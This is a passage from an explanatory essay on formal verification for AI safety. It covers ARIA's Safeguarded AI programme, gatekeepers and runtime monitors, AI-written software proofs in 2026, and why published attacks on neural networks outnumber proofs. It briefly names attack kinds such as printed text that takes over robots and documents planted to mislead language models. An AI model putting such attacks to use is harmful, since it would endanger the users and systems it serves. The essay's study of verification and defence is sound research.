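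The argument works the same way as the proof that a controller never leaves a safe set. It needs only limits on the starting state, so Dickson's demand for complete data is too strict. It also needs a quantity like energy that stays constant or only decreases. Engineers can find such a quantity for many machines, but nobody has found one for the spread of false beliefs or for a person's reaction to a persuasive message.

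Ammann hopes to use AI to find such quantities. A neural network learns a candidate, known as a neural certificate, and a small trusted program checks that it has the required properties. If the candidate is itself a network, checking it is the kind of problem that tools such as α,β-CROWN solve, with the same limits on scale. Ammann also wants systems to compare what they observe with their world model while they run, which could reveal bad starting data or a wrong model before much harm is done. This is sensible, but it means accepting Dickson's point that the proof alone is not enough.

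### Will AI help in time?

Dickson also argued that advances in AI would not greatly improve formal models until it was too late. In his reply, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points and agrees that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he thinks the past is a poor guide, because within a decade we will likely face much more powerful adversaries and have AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

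Recent results support Omohundro's view about software. By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Gross and Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs for transformers, took part in that project. These results mostly don't address Dickson's objections about the physical world. An AI can be good at finding proofs without knowing how a virus behaves in a body, and finding out may require experiments that reasoning can't replace.

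### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded the most direct attempt to carry out the proposal. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In May 2026 Ammann published a revised thesis that differs a good deal from the first.

| | First thesis (2024) | Revised thesis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that frontier AI can be useful under mathematical guarantees, and build consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | Use AI to make formal modelling and verification far faster and more widely applicable, and so make society more resilient |
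| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | Included | Expanded |
| Machine learning | £18 million earmarked for fine-tuning models | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Business- and safety-critical systems | Purely digital systems added, with cybersecurity first |

Ammann gives two reasons for the changes. AI has advanced faster than the programme expected, which led ARIA to spend the fine-tuning money on tools instead. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. A gatekeeper protects the world from powerful AI only if the people who run such systems use one, which a proof cannot ensure.

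The programme has kept the three parts of the original proposal: a common mathematical language for world models, specifications that limit the probability of harm, and certificates that a small program can check. What it aims to prove safe has changed. Its first target is now cybersecurity, which avoids much of Dickson's objection about the physical world because software is already a formal object. There is a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by a red team on real systems, including a piloted helicopter.

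Power grids, transport and medical devices are meant to come later. For some of these, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how the three behave together. This is runtime assurance on a larger scale, and engineers have more experience with it than with any other part of the plan. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, for example, she suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. That is a much more modest aim, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

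The programme also depends on the AI systems it uses. Ammann plans for AI agents to write large numbers of models, specifications and proofs without anyone having to trust them blindly. A proof checker will catch an invalid proof, but not a specification that leaves out an important danger. Ammann expects that the specifications and assumptions will be the main things people have to trust, so people will have to examine them carefully. She wants tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. One open question she lists is whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

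Other supporters have moved in the same direction. A newsletter on the field's progress dropped "GSAI" (Guaranteed Safe AI) from its name and became *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* (2025), with a focus on security. An early 2026 issue, *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* (2026), calls the original programme "controversial scifi", though its writer had always hoped the programme would succeed. The issue predicts "aggressive AI security applications" under Ammann. Some people in this movement now present formal verification as one layer of defence among several.

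A regulator who receives a valid proof from another organisation also needs to know that it concerns the system in use. Cryptography can help with part of this by proving that a particular output came from a particular model, without revealing the model's weights. Recent software does this for GPT-2 at about 174 tokens a minute, and checking the result takes a few seconds at most. The cryptographic proof does not establish whether the text is safe, only which model produced it.

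## Why attacks outnumber proofs

Researchers publish far more attacks on neural networks than proofs about them. Nobody has measured the ratio properly, but existing counts leave little doubt about which is more common. The causes are harder to establish, and better tools would remove only some of them.

### Counting the papers

The best-known count of papers on adversarial examples comes from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. His reading list (Carlini, 2018), which he last updated in November 2019, linked to an unfiltered list of more than 1,000 papers. That list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, so it grew by an average of at most about 180 papers a month between those dates.

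A group at Waseda University now continues the list with a text classifier trained on Carlini's entries, which they apply every week to new papers on the preprint server arXiv. From 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, the classifier selected 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month. The two lists together contain about 16,500 papers.

Judging by their titles, 18 of the 40 August papers that the classifier scored highest present attacks, 15 present defences, and the other seven do both or neither. None of the 40 titles mentions a proof or a certificate. At least four lower-scoring titles contain the word "certified" or "certifiable", so the lists also include some work on guarantees.

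The classifier also makes mistakes. In tests, it scored a paper from Carlini's list higher than an unrelated paper 99.8 per cent of the time. But the group keeps every paper that scores at least 40 per cent, which includes some unrelated ones, such as work on protecting websites against malicious database commands.

No reliable count of verification papers exists to compare with these figures. The total would depend heavily on which of randomised smoothing, certified training and closed-loop control it included.

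### How much of the gap is an artefact

Verification researchers often publish at conferences on programming languages or computer-aided verification, where people who follow machine learning may not notice their work. This affects the two lists less because they draw on a preprint server that both communities use, but they still omit any paper that was never posted there.

Differences in vocabulary are probably a bigger problem. The Waseda classifier was trained on papers about adversarial examples, so it favours papers that use the same words. It could miss a proof that a drone's controller is stable, because such a proof may never mention an adversary.

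Work on attacks and work on proofs also overlap, because verifiers search for counterexamples too. In VNN-COMP 2026, 37 per cent of the queries that α,β-CROWN settled were refutations. The same tool produced 1,982 proofs, so individual proofs are not rare. But there are few papers about proofs, and especially few proofs about networks that people use.

These objections could make the gap much smaller but are unlikely to reverse it. If only a third of the 2,806 papers present attacks, that is still about 935 in a year. Thirteen verifiers competed in VNN-COMP 2026, and each team would have needed to publish about 70 papers that year to match that. Many verification researchers don't enter the competition, but it would take a very large number of them to make up the difference.

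### One input against all inputs

An attacker needs only one input that breaks a property, while a proof has to cover every input in the set. For the example network, the point (1, 0) refutes claim C (y ≤ 1.5), but the proof of claim B (y ≤ 2.5) took three cases with a bound for each. The same difference appeared on a larger scale in VNN-COMP 2026, where the basic tool SuperSimple came close to α,β-CROWN in the number of counterexamples but not in the number of proofs.

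The need to cover all inputs can't fully explain why proofs are rarer than attacks, because chip makers face the same need and routinely verify their designs. For some neural networks, a proof even takes less work than an attack. Running SortNet once can prove it robust to small changes in a picture, while an attack has to run it many times. The difficulty of covering all inputs therefore depends on the network.

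### False properties

A proof may also be missing because the property is false. People who ask why there are so few proofs can easily overlook this because they tend to assume the property is true.

At ε = 8/255, attacks succeeded on almost half of the images that De Palma's adversarially trained classifier classified correctly without an attack. Each of those images has a counterexample, so no sound verifier can prove the classifier robust there. Networks with ordinary training do much worse. Researchers therefore have many attacks to publish but few proofs, because fragile networks often lack the robustness a proof would establish.

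But proofs are scarce only partly because the properties are false. At ε = 2/255, a network of the same design withstood the attacks on most pictures, yet the verifier could prove it robust on hardly any. The attacks may have missed counterexamples for some of these unproved pictures, but it is unlikely that they missed them for nearly all.

### Computing cost

The computation an attack needs grows slowly with the size of the network. Running a fully connected network with n layers of N neurons takes about nN² multiplications. An attack that takes 100 steps from each of 20 starting points computes 2,000 gradients. Each gradient takes about as long as three runs of the network, so the attack takes about as long as 6,000 runs.

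For a network with n layers of N neurons each, DeepPoly's linear bounds take about n²N³ operations, or about as much computation as running the network once per neuron. For nine layers of 200 neurons, that is 1,800 runs, which is less computation than the attack takes. A network with a million neurons would require the equivalent of a million runs. If the bounds are too loose, branch and bound has to compute new ones after each split. Because the verification problem is NP-complete, probably no method can keep this work small for every query.

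Attacks get easier as the radius ε grows, because any counterexample in a small ball is also in every larger ball around the same point. Proofs, however, get harder with larger ε, as the Reluplex tests showed.

Processing power is probably not the main obstacle, because proofs about useful networks are still rare even though the ACAS Xu queries that took Reluplex hours now take seconds. Most tools in VNN-COMP 2026 proved nothing about a tiny drone controller. The amount of computation a proof needs depends less on the network's size than on how many neurons can change state within the input region being checked, and training greatly affects that number.

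### Missing specifications

Few useful properties have a formal definition, as in the stop sign example. This does not at first seem to explain why attacks are more common than proofs, because attacks and proofs for image classifiers usually concern the same property, that the label stays the same within ε.

Attackers often don't need a formal property. Someone who attacks a chatbot only has to read its answer and recognise it as harmful. A verifier would need a definition of harm that covers every possible answer, and a precise set of prompts for the proof to cover.

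If proofs are rarer partly because they need precise definitions, attacks should outnumber proofs most where those definitions are lacking. The August papers that Waseda University lists fit that prediction. They include attacks that make speech models talk without stopping, clothing that hides people from detectors, printed text that takes control of robots, and misleading documents planted for language models to find. It is hard to define the set of inputs that a proof against any of these attacks should cover. But these papers are only moderate evidence for the explanation, because many of the networks involved are also too large for current verifiers.

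### Attacks on deployed models

Attack methods usually carry over to new systems with little change. A gradient attack works on any network whose gradients the attacker can compute, and a black-box attack needs only the system's outputs. The Waseda list includes an attack on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Each new kind of product is a new target for attackers and probably leads to another paper.

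A verifier needs a sound rule for every operation in the network. Attention, for example, required new rules. A verifier also needs the network's weights. Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders can attack these models but can't verify them.

Proofs are rarer than attacks mostly because proofs take so much computation and because specifications are missing. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. Anyone can download large language models with open weights, yet researchers have proved only narrow results about them, such as the stability of one prediction under tiny changes. Saying that attacks apply to deployed models while proofs cover small ones therefore largely restates the gap without explaining it.

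### Careers, buyers and regulators

Attacks may help a researcher's career more than proofs do. A surprising failure of a well-known model is easy to explain and can take only weeks to find, while a competitive verifier has usually taken a team several years to build. No one seems to have measured whether universities, journals or employers prefer attacks.

The sample of 40 titles gives some evidence against the simplest career explanation, which is that researchers are rewarded for breaking networks and not for protecting them. If that were true, defences should be scarce, but the sample has 15 defences and 18 attacks. None of the 15 defence titles mentions a proof. A career explanation would therefore have to account for why so few of the researchers who build defences prove that they work. For example, reviewers may accept a defence that withstands the known attacks, which makes the extra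 work of a proof hard to justify.

Buyers of ordinary software have become more interested in proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that the number of verification startups has "skyrocketed" and that growing cybersecurity risks make proofs more valuable. Buyers of classifiers, however, have to weigh proofs against accuracy. De Palma's networks with certified training were easier to verify than the adversarially trained ones but less accurate. A buyer who turns them down may still value proofs, but less than accuracy.

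Regulators rarely demand proofs either, and the safety standards that mention formal methods for machine learning only recommend them. Requiring proofs would probably lead to more of them for small controllers, which today's tools can handle. It could not do so for large vision or language models, because no company could comply. The lack of demand may therefore be both a cause and a result of the lack of usable methods.

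### Expert labour and the software proofs of 2026

Proofs about ordinary programs used to be rare for a simpler reason: few people could write them. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took years of expert work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. A language model's mistakes in writing a proof do no harm, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid step and the model can try again.

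His prediction came true within a year. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs Claude had written about 123 software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the work took a few weeks.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzz test is a small program that passes the input to the library, and its starting point is called an entry point. The team turned each test into a theorem:

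for all inputs b shorter than 64 MB: program P, run on b, exits normally

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). The theorem has the same form as a verification query for a neural network. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's small core checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, cites about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

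EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, and they don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.
- Each program runs as a single thread, with all the library code it needs built in.
- The program is compiled for RISC-V processors, while most personal computers and servers use other types.
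- Linux behaves as the mathematical model describes, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

When Claude found a bug, it wrote a patch, and the proof then applies to the patched version. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the targets that remained unproved and has invited others to check the results.

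A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer, so proving that it never crashes is a modest result. According to OpenNET, Claude proved a stronger property in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard. This was possible because the standard already specified what zlib should do.

### AlphaProof Code and the x86 proof

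Google DeepMind followed in November. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that its AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean. The proofs verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. These security properties are stronger than an absence of crashes, because a program that leaked every message could still satisfy the crash theorem.

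The proofs don't cover the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program is a test harness for two-person conversations and doesn't include all of Signal's code library. The article also gives a length of about 6.5 million lines, roughly twice DeepMind's figure.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the run of a complete Linux program on an x86 processor, the kind used in ordinary computers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Two companies produced it with AI models and guidance from human experts. x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V instructions, but working with the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler.

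For ordinary software, these results strongly support the view that proofs were rare because the labour to write them was scarce. Once AI systems could write proofs, large proofs about existing programs appeared within weeks. The programs were as complicated as before, and no regulator had asked for the proofs.

### Why cheap proofs help less with networks

Neural network verification never had the same shortage of labour, because verifiers such as Reluplex and its successors find most of the proofs automatically. Building the verifiers took experts, but Vibecheck shows that an AI system can now do most of that work too. The resulting verifier is excellent, like α,β-CROWN, but has much the same limits.

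Programs also have a structure that keeps proofs short. Take a program that copies n values into a buffer with 100 places:

```
if n > 100: stop
for i from 0 to n - 1:
    buffer[i] = input[i]
```

Inside the loop, i is at most n − 1, and n is at most 100, so i never exceeds 99 and every value lands inside the buffer. This short argument covers every possible input because the programmer added the first line to guarantee this. An AI system that writes proofs can look for such lines and build on them. A trained network has no line written to prevent it from classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Any robustness it has comes from many weights acting together, so a proof usually has to calculate with all of them.

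Networks are also harder to repair than programs. If the first line of the program were missing, Claude could add it, and the program would still do its job. A counterexample in a network doesn't identify a faulty line to fix. Retraining may remove the counterexample, but it can also change the answers for other inputs or make the network less accurate.

Software has another advantage, because almost everyone agrees that programs shouldn't crash. A feed-forward network meets the equivalent requirement almost automatically, since it always finishes and returns a list of numbers, but people care about whether those numbers are right. Local robustness is the closest thing networks have to a general-purpose property, but it often doesn't hold, and even when it does, the answer can be wrong.

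### AI-written specifications

An AI system could try to write the missing specifications too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but they support their argument with other researchers' tests.

In one test, Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. It returned a model that essentially came from the appendix of a well-known paper and had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Leading AI systems wrote formal models that scored almost 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

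Another test started from the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system translated the claim into Lean but made x a natural number. Because no natural number satisfies the condition 3^x = 5, the translated claim is provable. In a third test, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the formal statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5 per cent matched the original meaning.

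The same mistake is possible in a query about a network. Suppose someone checking claim C (y ≤ 1.5) for the example network swaps the limits on the first input:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] -1.0))
```

No number satisfies both lines, so no counterexample exists. A sound verifier will report claim C as proved, although the network returns 2 at (1, 0). A user can catch this error by checking that at least one input meets the conditions. A specification that permits some inputs but omits the dangerous ones is much harder to catch.

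Networks do avoid one problem that Tolmach and Klaus describe. A verifier reads the weights directly from the network's file, so no AI system has to write a model of what the network computes. A mistake in the specification is therefore more likely to be about what people want from the network than about how it works.

### Where cheap proofs could still help

The code around a network is ordinary software. AI systems could prove that the program running the network keeps rounding errors within stated limits, which existing tools can rarely prove even for small networks. They could also verify the monitor that overrides a network, or a program that checks proof certificates. These proofs would close gaps between a verified network and a working product, though they would not show that the network recognises stop signs.

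AI systems might also find shorter proofs about the weights themselves. Gross and colleagues did this by hand for small transformers, using an explanation of how each network worked. Such explanations take a lot of skilled labour to produce, so AI could help greatly here. The noise in trained weights would still be a problem.

### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the shortage of proofs is that trained weights are hard to reason about. At ε = 2/255, De Palma compared an adversarially trained network with one that had certified training. The two had the same design, task and property to prove, and they withstood attacks about equally well. The other possible explanations, which are careers, regulators and the need to cover every input, also applied equally to both. Only the training differed, yet the share of pictures with a proof was 1.2 per cent for the first network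 and 64.4 per cent for the second.

Missing specifications rank second among the reasons. They can't explain the difference between those two networks, but they explain why even a perfect verifier would have little to prove about a chatbot. The evidence for this reason is weaker because the systems without specifications also tend to be the largest, which makes the two effects hard to separate. False properties matter most for networks with ordinary training and for larger values of ε, where attacks succeed on many of the pictures and so no proof of robustness is possible for them.

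Proofs must cover every input, but this ranks lower among the reasons they are rarer than attacks because it applies to every query, including the easy ones. It does explain why large networks and loose bounds hinder proofs much more than attacks.

A shortage of experts would be the main reason proofs are rare for ordinary software, but it is a minor reason for neural networks. AI companies may have started with software simply because cyberattacks are an urgent problem, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. A similar effort on neural networks could still produce surprises, especially in finding explanations that shorten proofs.

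Careers, buyers and regulators come last because there is little evidence about their effects. They may well influence how many papers people write, but De Palma's comparison doesn't measure that. A regulator could test part of this explanation by requiring proofs for one class of small controllers, where the tools already work, and seeing whether more proofs appear.
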